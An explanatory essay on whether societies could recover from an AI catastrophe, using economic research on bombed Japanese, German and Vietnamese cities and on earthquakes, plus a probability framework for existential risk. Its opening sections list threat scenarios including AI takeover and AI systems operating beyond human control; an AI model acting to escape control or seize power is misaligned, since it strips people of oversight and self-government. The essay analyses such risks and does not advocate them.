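# Could Societies Recover from a Large AI Catastrophe? What the Record of Bombed Cities, Earthquakes and Collapsed States Shows

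## The argument from past recoveries, and what counts as recovery

Wars, earthquakes, epidemics and political breakdown have ruined many cities and some whole states. Historians and economists have studied what happened to these places over the following decades, usually by measuring population, buildings, jobs or output, and many of the places recovered. Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this record because they want to know whether a society could recover if AI systems, or people using them, caused a disaster on the scale of a war.

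The case that societies could recover starts from rebound, the return of a damaged city or society towards the size, output or position it had before a shock. A shock is a sudden event that destroys people, property or organisation, such as an air raid. The best-known evidence comes from Japan. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, the economists Davis and Weinstein (2002) studied the Allied bombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War, which they rank among the most powerful shocks to relative city sizes in history. Most of the cities regained their place in the distribution of city sizes within about 15 years. In a second paper, on 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a bombed city typically regained its population, its share of the country's manufacturing and its particular mix of industries. According to *The Economic Dynamics of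 City Structure*, Hiroshima regained its prewar layout within five years of the atomic bomb. Looking beyond Japan, Vale and Campanella conclude in *The resilient city*, from disasters worldwide, that people in modern times have rarely left a destroyed city in ruins.

No such record exists for the whole world, so we have to rely on estimates. *Civilisation resilience*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, cites the researcher Luisa Rodriguez on a nuclear war and nuclear winter that kill between 90 and 99.99 per cent of people. She estimates a roughly 90 to 97 per cent chance that civilisation would eventually recover. The higher death toll would leave about 800,000 of the world's eight billion people alive. The estimate is one researcher's judgement about an unprecedented event, and it sets no time limit for recovery.

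*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page for general readers, describes how some people apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that because humans have survived every disaster so far, and many would probably survive even a global nuclear war, an AI takeover that caused mass death would still be unlikely to kill everyone.

### The premises and the six conditions of rebound

The strongest form of the argument is that societies would probably recover from many of the AI catastrophes people fear, because these would cause the same kind of destruction that societies have recovered from before. Societies have made up enormous losses of buildings and people, often within a generation. They could do so because the destruction left other things in place, including survivors, skills, working governments and unharmed regions nearby.

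This reasoning does not require AI disasters to be rare or mild, and it covers many of them, not all. A critic can accept everything in it about Japan and still reject the conclusion, by denying that the feared disasters resemble the bombing of a city in the ways that matter. Most of the disagreement lies there, because the scenarios differ a great deal from one another:

- AI-assisted cyberattacks, or runaway interactions among AI systems, cut off electricity, payments and food deliveries.
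- People use AI to design a pathogen and start a pandemic.
- AI systems help to start or widen a war between nuclear powers.
- Governments shut down networks or power grids to stop a dangerous AI system, and the shutdown itself does great damage.
- A small group uses AI to seize a government, or the world, and to stay in power.
- AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This is loss of control, in the definition that Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, takes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review of AI risks.
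- Institutions come to rely on AI instead of people, and human influence drains away without any single disaster, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

To compare such different events with bombed cities, one has to know what a damaged society needs in order to rebound. It may need as many as six things, and each of them gives a question to put to any disaster, past or imagined:

1. Has the shock ended, so that nothing knocks down what people rebuild?
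2. Did enough people survive to do the work and raise another generation?
3. Did know-how survive, including the skills that workers pass on in practice and never fully write down?
4. Do institutions still work well enough to keep order, honour agreements and pay for repairs?
5. Can undamaged places send food, materials, money and people?
6. Do people still make the decisions, including the decision to rebuild?

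Each of these conditions may matter, and we need the historical cases to judge how much. A city might recover without outside help if its own farms and workshops survived. The sixth condition seems harder for any society to do without, because a population with no say over its land, energy and machines cannot choose to rebuild, however many skilled people it has.

### Catastrophe, collapse and existential catastrophe

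An AI catastrophe is a disaster on a national or world scale caused by AI systems or by people using them. Other writers define catastrophe differently. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger describes a forecasting study that set the threshold at the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population (around 800 million people today) within five years. The U.S. Code gives no number, and defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, notes that the term has no single crisp definition. A threshold in deaths makes forecasts easy to score, but it excludes a bloodless seizure of power and any disaster that ruins only one country.

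Collapse is the loss of most of a society's population, organisation or technical capacity within a few decades or less. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, as reported in Roman's *Theories and Models*, considers only organisation and says that a society collapses when it rapidly loses a significant part of its established social and political complexity. Under either definition, a state can collapse while most of its people survive. Collapse also need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes how long the loss lasts from whether the society can recover, so a society might remain poor and disorganised for centuries and still be able to recover.

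An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The U.S. Code limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would end in extinction, but philosophers usually define the term more broadly. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares the definitions in the literature, including those of Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Bostrom's definition covers extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential of intelligent life from Earth, while Ord's is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both include a nuclear war after which advanced technology never returns, and a totalitarian government that takes permanent control of the world.

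The word "permanent" in these definitions is difficult to apply. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that conquers the world with the help of powerful AI. The technology has made the regime impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows this. A resistance forms, and people expect to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. This is lock-in, a state of affairs that can keep itself in place indefinitely against attempts to change it, but the people living under it could not tell it from a dictatorship that would eventually end. In a companion case, the population has a 1 per cent chance of escape. The loss is then not certain to be permanent, but Greaves still counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe because it makes a far worse future overwhelmingly likely.

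Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible; anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain what would keep every route to recovery closed. If a city lay empty for 200 years, we cannot tell from the length of time alone whether recovery was slow or was never going to happen.

### Four measures of recovery

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes recovery measures as those that help restore normal function after a shock. That description is adequate for a power grid, but there are at least four ways to define what was normal for a city or country, and whether it has recovered can depend on which one is used.

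Relative size compares a place with others, for instance by its share of the national population. Davis and Weinstein used this measure because they wanted to explain how people spread themselves across a country, for which only proportions matter. Absolute level compares a place's population or output with what it was before the shock. A stricter standard is the path expected without the shock, which includes the growth the place would have had in the meantime. Nobody can observe that path, so researchers estimate it from the earlier trend or from similar places that escaped damage. The last measure is self-government, the ability of a place's residents to choose how it is run and to change their minds later.

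An invented city illustrates the differences. Before a war, the city has one million people in a country of 20 million, grows by 1 per cent a year, and elects its mayor. Air raids then kill 100,000 residents and drive out 400,000 more. The whole country suffers, and an occupying army appoints the mayor from then on.

| | Before the raids | 15 years after | 25 years after | 50 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
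| City's population | 1.00 million | 0.80 million | 1.00 million | 1.65 million |
| Country's population | 20 million | 16 million | 20 million | 33 million |
| City's share of the country | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| City's population had it kept growing at 1% a year | – | 1.16 million | 1.28 million | 1.64 million |
| Who picks the mayor | Voters | The army | The army | The army |

Whether and when the city recovered depends on the measure, so a headline could accurately give any of several answers. The city regained its relative size after 15 years, when its population was still a fifth below its earlier level. Its population returned to that level after 25 years and caught up with its expected path after 50. By the measure of self-government, the city has not recovered at all.

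Published recovery times need the same careful reading. Davis and Weinstein estimate that most Japanese cities regained their relative position in about 15 years. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a Broadstreet blog article on bombing research, summarises the same study as finding a return to prewar population trends in about two decades. Relative size also misses more of the loss as the scale of a disaster grows. If every city in the world lost half its people, each city's share would stay the same and the measure would show no loss.

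Self-government should be considered separately because a society can do well on the other three measures without it. Gruetzemacher applies this to AI, writing that a recovery that restored infrastructure but concentrated power, or closed off future choices, "would be inadequate". People disagree about whether political freedom tends to return along with population and industry. The philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead have suggested that values, and democracy in particular, would probably be worse after a collapse of civilisation. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for that view is weaker than its confident tone suggests. The essay's main conclusion is that the outcome is uncertain, though it judges that a society would quite likely keep or regain democracy after a collapse.

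Recovery by any of the four measures does not bring back the dead. When the invented city reaches a million people again, newcomers and children have replaced the 100,000 people killed in the raids. Calling a disaster survivable for a society means that the society could continue afterwards, even though many of its people would have died.

### Where evidence of rebound enters the risk

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a piece of bookkeeping that places the historical record within the larger question. They split the chance of an existential catastrophe into two parts:

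existential risk = chance of catastrophe × (1 − Q) + chance of a permanent loss reached without any catastrophe

"Catastrophe" here means a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe. Q is the chance that, after such a catastrophe, humanity avoids every kind of permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki list three kinds: extinction, a collapse that nobody can reverse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the future and any realistic means of regaining it. The equation's final term covers paths to permanent loss that involve no catastrophe, of which gradual disempowerment is the main example. The equation follows from the ordinary rule for multiplying probabilities, so it holds whatever the numbers are. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates for it.

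In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, Q is 95 per cent, and the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe is 3 per cent. Permanent loss after a catastrophe contributes 20 per cent × 5 per cent, or 1 per cent, which brings the total to 4 per cent. If new historical research or better preparation justified raising Q to 99 per cent, permanent loss after a catastrophe would be one-fifth as likely, but the total would fall only to 3.2 per cent. Even a Q of 100 per cent would leave 3 per cent. Halving the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe, with Q still at 95 per cent, would reduce the total to 2.5 per cent.

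Evidence of rebound bears only on Q. Every case in the record starts with a disaster that has already struck, so the cases can inform a judgement about what tends to follow disasters, but not about how often AI will cause one. They also provide no evidence about losses that arrive without a shock, since a study of bombed cities includes no city that gradually lost its independence while its buildings stood and its trade grew. Preparations for recovery, such as stronger institutions or spare power supplies, might also make a catastrophe less likely, but the rebuilding of Hiroshima is not evidence that they would.

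Even for Q, the record is only partial evidence, because humanity has to avoid all three kinds of permanent loss, and counts of people and factories bear mainly on extinction and irreversible collapse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after a catastrophe the chance of avoiding extinction is 99 per cent, of avoiding irreversible collapse 99 per cent, and of avoiding permanent disempowerment 97 per cent. Multiplying the three could give the wrong answer, since a single cause may bring about several of the losses at once. Q could lie anywhere from 95 to 97 per cent, and it could not be higher than 97 per cent even if research on ruined cities ruled out the first two dangers.

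Q is also an average over very different events. Of the 20 percentage points of catastrophe in the earlier example, 19 might consist of blackouts, pandemics and wars from which societies always recover, and one of takeovers from which they never do. Q is then 95 per cent. Further proof that cities recover from bombing would not change this estimate, because it already treats such disasters as fully recoverable and the only remaining doubt concerns takeovers. Q can also fall when the world becomes safer. If governments removed ten of the 19 points of recoverable risk, the world would avoid a great deal of death and destruction, but existential risk would stay at 4 per cent and Q would drop to 90 per cent.

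## Bombed cities

The air raids of the Second World War are among the best-measured sudden disasters to hit cities. They did enormous damage in a short time, struck some cities and spared others, and then stopped, so economists can compare how the two groups developed afterwards. Any historical case for a high estimate of Q for AI-assisted blackouts or wars has to rest largely on these raids.

### Japan's recovery in numbers

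Allied bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, 2.2 million in all. The bombing wiped out two-thirds of productive capacity, killed about 300,000 people and left 40 per cent of the population homeless. Some cities lost half their inhabitants, counting the dead, the missing and those who fled. A single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed at least 80,000 people. But Tokyo lost 50.8 per cent of its built-up area over the whole war, about the same as the median of 50.9 per cent for the 66 cities.

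Davis and Weinstein used census figures up to 1965 to follow 303 cities that had more than 30,000 inhabitants in 1925. Most escaped serious bombing, and their growth suggests how the others would have fared without it. Which cities were badly bombed depended partly on factors unrelated to their growth prospects. Sapporo, in the north, was largely out of the bombers' range. American planners spared Kyoto because they believed that destroying such a historic city might stiffen Japanese resistance. Nagasaki was hit by an atomic bomb because clouds hid the primary target, Kokura.

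To find out how much of the wartime loss lasted, Davis and Weinstein take the logarithm of each city's share of the national population and describe it with two equations:

log share = the city's usual level + its current deviation

next period's deviation = ρ × current deviation + a new shock

The number ρ (rho) is the fraction of a shock that persists from one period to the next. If ρ is 1, a city that loses a fifth of its share has no tendency to regain it. If ρ is 0, the whole shock is gone by the next period. If ρ is 0.5, half of the loss remains after one period and a quarter after two.

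These equations imply that a shock leads to later growth of (ρ − 1) times its size. Davis and Weinstein therefore regressed each city's growth between 1947 and 1960 on its growth between 1940 and 1947. A slope of 0 would mean that the bombed cities regained none of the ground they had lost relative to the others, and a slope of −1 that they regained all of it.

Wartime growth is an imperfect measure of the bombing, because cities also grew and shrank in the 1940s for other reasons. To isolate the effect of the raids, Davis and Weinstein used deaths per resident and destroyed buildings per resident as instruments. An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. They predicted each city's wartime growth from these two numbers, then compared only the predicted part with growth after the war. The two instruments account for 41 per cent of the variation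 in wartime growth. Destroyed buildings were the stronger predictor, because people usually left a city when they had nowhere to live.

The method would still give misleading results if the bombers had happened to hit fast-growing cities hardest, because growth that would have happened anyway would look like recovery. Davis and Weinstein therefore repeated the calculation, accounting for each city's growth from 1925 to 1940, and then extended it to 1965.

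| Postwar period | Prewar growth included? | Slope (ρ − 1) | Part of the loss remaining (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1960 | No | −1.048 | None |
| 1947–1960 | Yes | −0.759 | About 24% |
| 1947–1965 | Yes | −1.027 | None |

The first slope is slightly beyond −1, but by less than its margin of error, which means the typical bombed city had regained its former relative size by 1960. The second row uses a harder standard, a return to the path cities were on before the war, and shows that about 24 per cent of the loss remained in 1960. The best estimate for 1965 is that none remained, but it is the least precise of the three. Its standard error of 0.163 gives a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.71 to −1.35, so the data do not rule out that more than a quarter of the loss remained after 20 years.

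The populations of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by between 55 and 96 per cent from 1947 to 1960, and government reconstruction spending accounts for less than one percentage point of that growth. But the sums were small, and a disproportionate share went to rural areas. The four places that received the most per head were small northern cities that American bombers never targeted. The spending figures also exclude most food aid, income support and industrial subsidies, because the authorities did not allocate these by location. Cities therefore recovered without much local rebuilding money, but a larger programme might still have helped, and national aid may have been important.

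### Reasons for returning

The simplest explanation for the recovery is that refugees went home. In the 144 cities that had any casualties, an average of only 1 per cent of residents died. Nearly everyone missing from the census had moved away, and Davis and Weinstein acknowledge that friends and family may have drawn them back regardless of a city's economic merits. This limits what we can learn from the Japanese record about AI catastrophes. The cities lost a huge part of their buildings but kept almost all of their people, whereas an engineered pandemic could kill much of the population and leave the buildings intact.

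Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the exceptions. Davis and Weinstein estimate that the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8 per cent of Hiroshima's people and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's, though they consider these figures too low. Hiroshima's city government estimates that 140,000 people had died by the end of 1945, or 40 per cent of the roughly 350,000 who lived there before the attack. Returning residents could not have replaced so many people. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, although Hiroshima took a little longer than most. They did so even though many Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against survivors, and nearby cities of similar size could have taken in the remaining residents.

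So newcomers must have had reasons to choose these places. One possible reason is that the places had lasting advantages, such as a harbour, a river or a wide plain, which bombs do not remove. Davis and Weinstein consider this the main explanation. They note that the regions of Japan that were densely settled in 1600 are largely the densely settled regions of today, although the economy has changed greatly. The naval city of Kure illustrates what happens when a city's advantage disappears too. Its population grew by half between 1925 and 1940, while Japan built up its fleet. After heavy bombing, and with almost no demand for warships, the city returned to its prewar size.

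The other possible explanation is agglomeration, the advantage that people and firms gain from being near many others. Shops want customers nearby, workers want a choice of employers, and employers want a choice of workers. Agglomeration can draw people back to a former centre, but it can also keep them away, because a centre that has lost its people has lost what made it attractive. The two explanations are hard to separate using population data alone, because a city on a good harbour usually has a large population as well.

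### Hiroshima's centre

The destruction inside Hiroshima allows a sharper test. The bomb flattened almost everything within two kilometres of the city centre and killed nearly everyone within one kilometre of the epicentre. Survivors crowded into the outskirts, and by November 1945 the districts more than three kilometres out held 142 per cent of their earlier population. The centre, previously the busiest part of the city, was now the emptiest. Hiroshima lies on a flat river delta and most of it was within six kilometres of the centre, so no district had much natural advantage over another.

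In *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, the economists Kohei Takeda and Atsushi Yamagishi used old city records to reconstruct the population and employment of 174 blocks. They compared each block's change in population density between 1936 and 1945 with its change over the next five years. As in the study of Japanese cities, a slope of −1 between the two changes means complete recovery. The slope was −0.71 by 1950, so the damaged blocks had regained roughly 70 per cent of their lost density relative to the rest of the city. The statistics rule out a complete return to the 1936 pattern. Part of the shortfall may not be due to the bomb, because the centre was already growing more slowly than the outskirts before the war.

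If good locations had caused the recovery, controlling for location should have moved the slope towards 0. When Takeda and Yamagishi controlled for altitude, soil, distance to water, stations and the port, and the condition of the remaining housing, the slope moved to −0.84. For blocks within three kilometres of the centre, it was −0.90. The old pattern also returned in Nagasaki, where the bomb missed the centre and destroyed an outlying district. The slope there was −0.88, and businesses did not move out to the newly empty land, so cleared land alone was evidently not enough to attract a city centre.

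Takeda and Yamagishi then built a mathematical model of the city. Its residents choose where to live and work with the future in mind, prefer shorter commutes, and get only occasional chances to move. Each block has fixed advantages, but it also becomes more productive as more people work there and more pleasant as more people live there. Using data for 1955 to 1975, they estimated that having 10 per cent more jobs per square kilometre makes a block about 1.9 per cent more productive, and that having 10 per cent more residents makes it about 1.8 per cent more attractive to live in.

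They next applied the model to 1950, a year they had not used to estimate it. The model reproduces the centre's recovery when it includes the effects of density, but not when they set those effects to zero and leave each block its fixed advantages. Takeda and Yamagishi conclude that agglomeration was the main force behind the recovery. That conclusion depends on their assumption that the blocks' fixed advantages in 1950 equalled the average for later years, when the centre had already recovered. It also depends on their estimate of agglomeration in production, which is well above the range of 0.3 to 0.8 per cent (for the same 10 per cent more jobs) in an older survey of such research, although several recent studies have found effects of similar strength to theirs.

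The model has another solution, in which the old centre never recovers. A block near the port, close to the company now known as Mazda, becomes the new centre, and by 1950 the old one is even emptier than it was just after the bombing. Economists call this multiple equilibria, meaning that more than one outcome can sustain itself because each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does. For example, a shopkeeper might earn 100 yen a day in the suburbs whatever other people do, but in the old centre she would earn 130 if others came back and 60 if they stayed away. She reopens in the centre if she expects others to return, which gives the next person a reason to return too, and otherwise she stays in the suburbs. If everyone reasons as she does, whichever outcome they all expect comes true.

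People in Hiroshima had several reasons to expect the centre to return:

- The city government published a recovery plan. It had hardly any money to carry it out, and by 1950 it had built only 3,000 public housing units in a city where the bomb had destroyed or damaged more than 70,000 buildings. But the plan told residents where the authorities expected the city to be.
- The law preserved prewar property rights. Few city dwellers owned land, and many of the owners near the centre were dead, so their return could not have refilled it. Even if landowners had made up 20 per cent of the population and every survivor had gone back to his or her old block, the model without agglomeration would still show no strong recovery. A few owners rebuilding in the old places may still have shown others where the centre would be.
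- The trams started running again fairly soon, and everyone knew where the castle had stood. Either could serve as an obvious meeting point.
- Stories about rebuilding displaced the early rumour that nothing would grow in Hiroshima for 75 years.

Takeda and Yamagishi do not try to decide which of these mattered most, and they have no direct record of what residents believed in 1945. They show only that expectations could have determined the outcome. A case they mention from Yokohama also suggests that expectations matter. The United States Army requisitioned that city's old centre for nearly ten years, and the centre moved to another district with good transport. Residents who could not go back had good reason to settle elsewhere.

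The two Japanese studies differ on whether recovery could have settled into more than one stable pattern. Davis and Weinstein, in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, tested for such multiple equilibria across Japanese cities and industries and found no support for them. Both results may be right, because two neighbourhoods on one flat delta are closer substitutes than a port and a mountain town. Expectations may therefore influence where in a city people rebuild more easily than whether they rebuild the city at all. If so, a credible plan and secure property rights could help a damaged society even when its government has little money, and a disaster that destroys confidence in a place could do lasting harm beyond the physical damage.

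### Germany, Vietnam and their neighbours

Germany suffered bombing on a similar scale and then split into two states with different economic systems, so comparing them can help show whether the rebound depends on what happens after the bombing stops. *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II* (Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, 2003) covers 81 West German and 22 East German cities. On average the raids had destroyed about 40 per cent of the housing in the larger cities, and almost 80 per cent of Würzburg. From 1942 the British often chose targets because their old centres would burn well or were easy to see from the air, and economic importance often did not decide the choice. This makes it less likely that the British chose cities with unusual prospects.

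Bombing affected city growth only temporarily in West Germany, as in Japan, but in East Germany the effect did not fade. Brakman and his co-authors think the different economic systems are the most likely reason. According to Broadstreet's summary of the research, central planning held back the rebuilding of housing. People cannot return to a city without homes, and private builders replace homes only where a house would sell for more than it costs to build. Under central planning, officials decided whether to rebuild, and they might have had other priorities.

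This is the clearest sign in the bombing research that survivors and a good location may not be enough for a city to rebound, and that institutions also affect whether it does. But it is only one comparison, and with a sample of just 22 cities, researchers can fail to detect a recovery that took place. East and West Germany also differed in many ways besides housing policy.

The West German results also need careful interpretation. Millions of German refugees arrived from the east after the war, more than making up for the country's wartime deaths and helping West German cities recover. Nguyen, an economist at the University of Groningen, warns that other changes, such as the decline of coal, could be mistaken for lasting effects of bombing. Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether German cities return to fixed natural sizes. Bosker, Brakman and colleagues (2006) found that the pattern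 of German city sizes fits theories in which a city's size itself makes it more productive. Under such theories, a large enough shock can permanently change a city's growth path.

Redding and Sturm (2006), in *The Costs of Remoteness*, found that after Germany was divided, population growth in West German cities near the new border fell substantially behind growth in other West German cities. They attributed this to lost market access, since the border had cut these cities off from customers and suppliers on the other side. The border lasted four decades, whereas a bombing raid ends in a night and leaves the region around a city open for trade. An AI catastrophe that permanently cut trade between regions could therefore hurt a city more in the long run than one that burned its buildings.

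Vietnam is much poorer than Germany or Japan, and it endured the most intense bombing campaign in military history. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, used American military records to compare 584 districts by how heavily they were bombed. Because the Americans may have bombed districts that already differed from the rest, Miguel and Roland used distance from the 17th parallel, the line that divided North from South Vietnam, as an instrument. Districts near the line received more bombs simply because of their location. The study found no robust negative effect of the bombing on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density through 2002. This extends the evidence for recovery to a poorer, less industrial country and to outcomes other than population. Miguel and Roland say only that local recovery can be rapid "under certain conditions",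 and they call for more research on other countries.

The results from neighbouring countries justify their caution. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) links the American bombing of Laos to lasting damage to economic growth. Broadstreet reports another study that found long-term harm in northern Laos but none in the south. It also describes research by Lin, which found that bombing held back local development in Cambodia because unexploded bombs still made good farmland unsafe decades later. The bombs were less likely to explode on impact in soft, fertile soil, so the best land often became the most dangerous.

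### Tokyo's burned neighbourhoods

A city can regain its population while some of its districts remain worse off. In *Destruction from Above*, Harada, Ito and Smith (2019) examined 2,286 Tokyo neighbourhoods, using aerial photographs from 1946 to 1948 to estimate how much of the housing area in each had burned. Wind, smoke, canals and wide roads spread or stopped the fires in ways nobody planned, so neighbouring districts often suffered very different amounts of damage. The researchers also accounted for each neighbourhood's distance from the bombers' aiming points and from the Imperial Palace, which crews had orders to avoid.

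More than half a century later, the burned neighbourhoods were slightly worse off. In the 2000 census, a neighbourhood that had burned down completely had an unemployment rate about 0.18 percentage points higher than an undamaged one, against an average of 4.3 per cent. Its share of professional and executive workers was a little over one point lower, and its residents averaged almost three months less schooling. In 2010 it also had about 13 per cent more thefts other than burglary. Burglaries were about 17 per cent less common, possibly because residents of the undamaged neighbourhoods, which are older and more close-knit, tend to leave their doors unlocked.

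These differences are small enough that Tokyo residents probably would not notice them in daily life, but it is surprising that they remain after decades of rapid growth. Harada and colleagues found that neither new high-rise housing nor the arrival of new residents explained much of the difference. In the version published five years later, Harada, Ito and Smith (2024) found that the worst-damaged neighbourhoods also had weaker neighbourhood associations. They suggest that communities rebuild through survivors' social ties, and that a neighbourhood with few survivors may stay at a disadvantage.

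Smith, writing for Broadstreet, also attributes the lasting harm to the slow start of rebuilding and the lack of a government programme to help or compensate victims of the Tokyo raids. If he is right, better policy could have prevented some of it. The study cannot test this, because no burned neighbourhood received such help.

This is consistent with the finding that Tokyo regained its place among Japanese cities, but it shows that the people who benefit from a recovery may not be those who suffered the loss. On Hondori, a well-known shopping street in Hiroshima, only about 28 per cent of the stores open in 1958 had been in the same place before the war, and the rest had opened after the bombing.

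### Losses that comparisons between cities cannot show

All these studies compare places that suffered more with places that suffered less, so they miss losses that every place shared. In a hypothetical country with three cities, each city loses a fifth of its people to wartime hunger, and air raids then drive out half of those who remain in city B. Over the next 15 years, B regains everyone it lost to the raids, but no city regains the people it lost to hunger. A comparison of the three cities would show that B had fully recovered, even though all three were still a fifth smaller than before the war.

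| | Before the war | Just after | 15 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 500,000 (50%) | 400,000 (58.8%) | 400,000 (50%) |
| City B (bombed) | 300,000 (30%) | 120,000 (17.6%) | 240,000 (30%) |
| City C | 200,000 (20%) | 160,000 (23.5%) | 160,000 (20%) |
| Whole country | 1,000,000 | 680,000 | 800,000 |

Davis and Weinstein's method would give a slope of exactly −1 here, indicating a complete recovery, even though the country still has 200,000 fewer people than before. The Vietnamese study has the same limit. It found that heavily bombed districts did no worse than lightly bombed ones, but a comparison between districts cannot show how rich Vietnam as a whole would have been without the war.

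Japan's bombed cities could also draw on help from cities that were largely undamaged. About 80 per cent of the cities in the study, with 37 per cent of the urban population, came through the raids virtually untouched, which Davis and Weinstein define as fewer than 100 casualties. Trains and roads largely kept working, so people who had fled could return once they found housing and a job. Because every bombed city had access to these intact places, the research does not measure how much they helped, and it cannot show how quickly a city would recover if the cities around it were also in ruins.

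These cities also recovered after the bombing had stopped. The heaviest attacks came in the last five months of the war, and after the surrender in August 1945 people could rebuild without fearing another raid. The estimates of ρ therefore describe recovery from a single shock, with no further attacks expected. If the 24 per cent of the loss remaining in 1960 reflects a steady rate of recovery, a city regained about a tenth of its remaining shortfall each year. At that rate, a city that lost 5 per cent of its people to new attacks every year would settle at roughly three-fifths of its normal relative size. Even that estimate assumes that people would go on rebuilding at the same pace when they knew that another attack was coming.

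## Earthquakes and the quality of government

The comparison of East and West Germany suggested that institutions affect whether a bombed city rebounds, but it covered only two states. Earthquakes provide more cases because they strike under every kind of government, and their timing is outside human control. PreventionWeb's *Global report on human settlements 2007, disaster at a glance*, a summary on a United Nations website, compares the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, which had a magnitude of 7.2 and killed 6,433 people, with the 1999 earthquake in Turkey's Marmara region, which had a magnitude of 7.4 and killed about 18,000. The summary links such differences between earthquakes of similar strength to how developed and how well prepared a city is. Well-constructed buildings save lives during an earthquake, but it is harder to establish whether good government speeds the recovery.

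Economic theory does not settle whether an earthquake does lasting economic harm, as Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues (2010) explain in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth*. In the traditional growth model, an earthquake destroys buildings and machines but not technology, so the economy grows faster for a while and returns to its old path. In models that assume increasing returns, which work much like agglomeration, the same destruction can leave a country on a lower path permanently.

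### Estimating the path without the disaster

To choose between these predictions, researchers need to know how a place would have done without the earthquake. Most of the studies below compare the affected place with a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of unaffected places. Researchers choose the weights so that the mix matches the affected place in the years before the disaster. They then keep the weights fixed and treat any later gap between the two as the effect of the disaster.

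Suppose an earthquake hits one province and misses two others, East and West. The figures are invented and show income per person in thousands of dollars.

| | 10 years before | 5 years before | Last year before | 10 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| West | 16 | 18 | 20 | 28 |
| Mix: 75% East, 25% West | 10 | 12 | 14 | 19 |
| Province hit by the earthquake | 10 | 12 | 14 | 17 |

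A mix of three parts East to one part West matches the damaged province's income in every year before the earthquake. In the first column, 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 10. Ten years after the earthquake, the mix has reached 19 and the province only 17, so the estimated loss is 2, or about 11 per cent. Compared with its own earlier income, the province has recovered, because it is richer than it was before the earthquake. Extending the province's earlier trend would predict an income of 18 and halve the estimated loss, because the trend leaves out West's faster growth in the later years.

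Real matches are never this neat, and researchers usually match places on trade, education and other characteristics as well as income. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they pretend that the disaster struck each unaffected place in turn and repeat the calculation. If only one of 40 such places shows a shortfall as large as the real one, chance alone would produce a result like that about once in 40 tries. The test cannot separate the earthquake's effects from those of a war or factory closure that follows soon after.

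### Four disasters and two revolutions

Cavallo and colleagues applied the method to disasters between 1970 and 2000, which they ranked by the share of the population killed. Each disaster in the top 1 per cent killed more than 233 people per million. Ten disasters passed that threshold, but the researchers had enough data and a close enough match for only four. They also studied 18 events from the top tenth of the ranking and 22 from the top quarter, and found no effect on income per person in either group.

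By contrast, ten years after the four worst disasters, income per person was on average 10 per cent lower than in the year of the disaster. The synthetic controls imply that it would otherwise have been 18 per cent higher. If income in the disaster year is 100, it was 90 ten years later instead of 118, or nearly a quarter less.

Two of the four disasters were earthquakes, in Nicaragua in 1972 and Iran in 1978, and revolutions followed in both countries in 1979. The other two were hurricanes, in Honduras in 1974 and the Dominican Republic in 1979, and no revolution followed. Cavallo and colleagues analyzed the pairs separately and found a large and lasting loss in Nicaragua and Iran but no significant loss in the other two countries. If Honduras and the Dominican Republic lost nothing, the average implies that Nicaragua and Iran were about 56 points below their expected level. They concluded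 that a natural disaster is unlikely to affect growth unless it triggers a radical political revolution, and they reported the same pattern in the version published in 2013.

Four cases are too few to support such a broad conclusion. The timing does support it in Nicaragua, where income dipped slightly for one year after the earthquake, was recovering well, and then fell much further after the Sandinista rebels overthrew the ruling Somoza family. Iran's losses are harder to interpret because the revolution came within months of the earthquake and the war with Iraq began in 1980, so nobody can say how much of the loss each caused. Both losses also followed earthquakes, while both comparison cases were hurricanes, so the type of disaster might explain the difference. With so few cases, one more country could change the result, and the sample omits six of the ten worst disasters.

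The disasters may also have helped cause the revolutions. Cavallo and colleagues cite the argument that President Somoza diverted relief money to luxury homes for the National Guard while homeless families lived in wooden shacks, and so lost much of his remaining support among businessmen and the middle class. In Iran, they add, the earthquake helped Ayatollah Khomeini's movement organise its Revolutionary Guard. They say they cannot establish that either disaster made revolution more likely. But if the disasters did contribute, excluding these two countries leaves out some of the harm.

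After an AI-assisted cyberattack, a government might likewise restore the power supply within weeks and still lose its authority because it handled the relief badly or corruptly. Any estimate of Q, the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss after a catastrophe, has to account for this kind of political damage.

### Friuli and Irpinia

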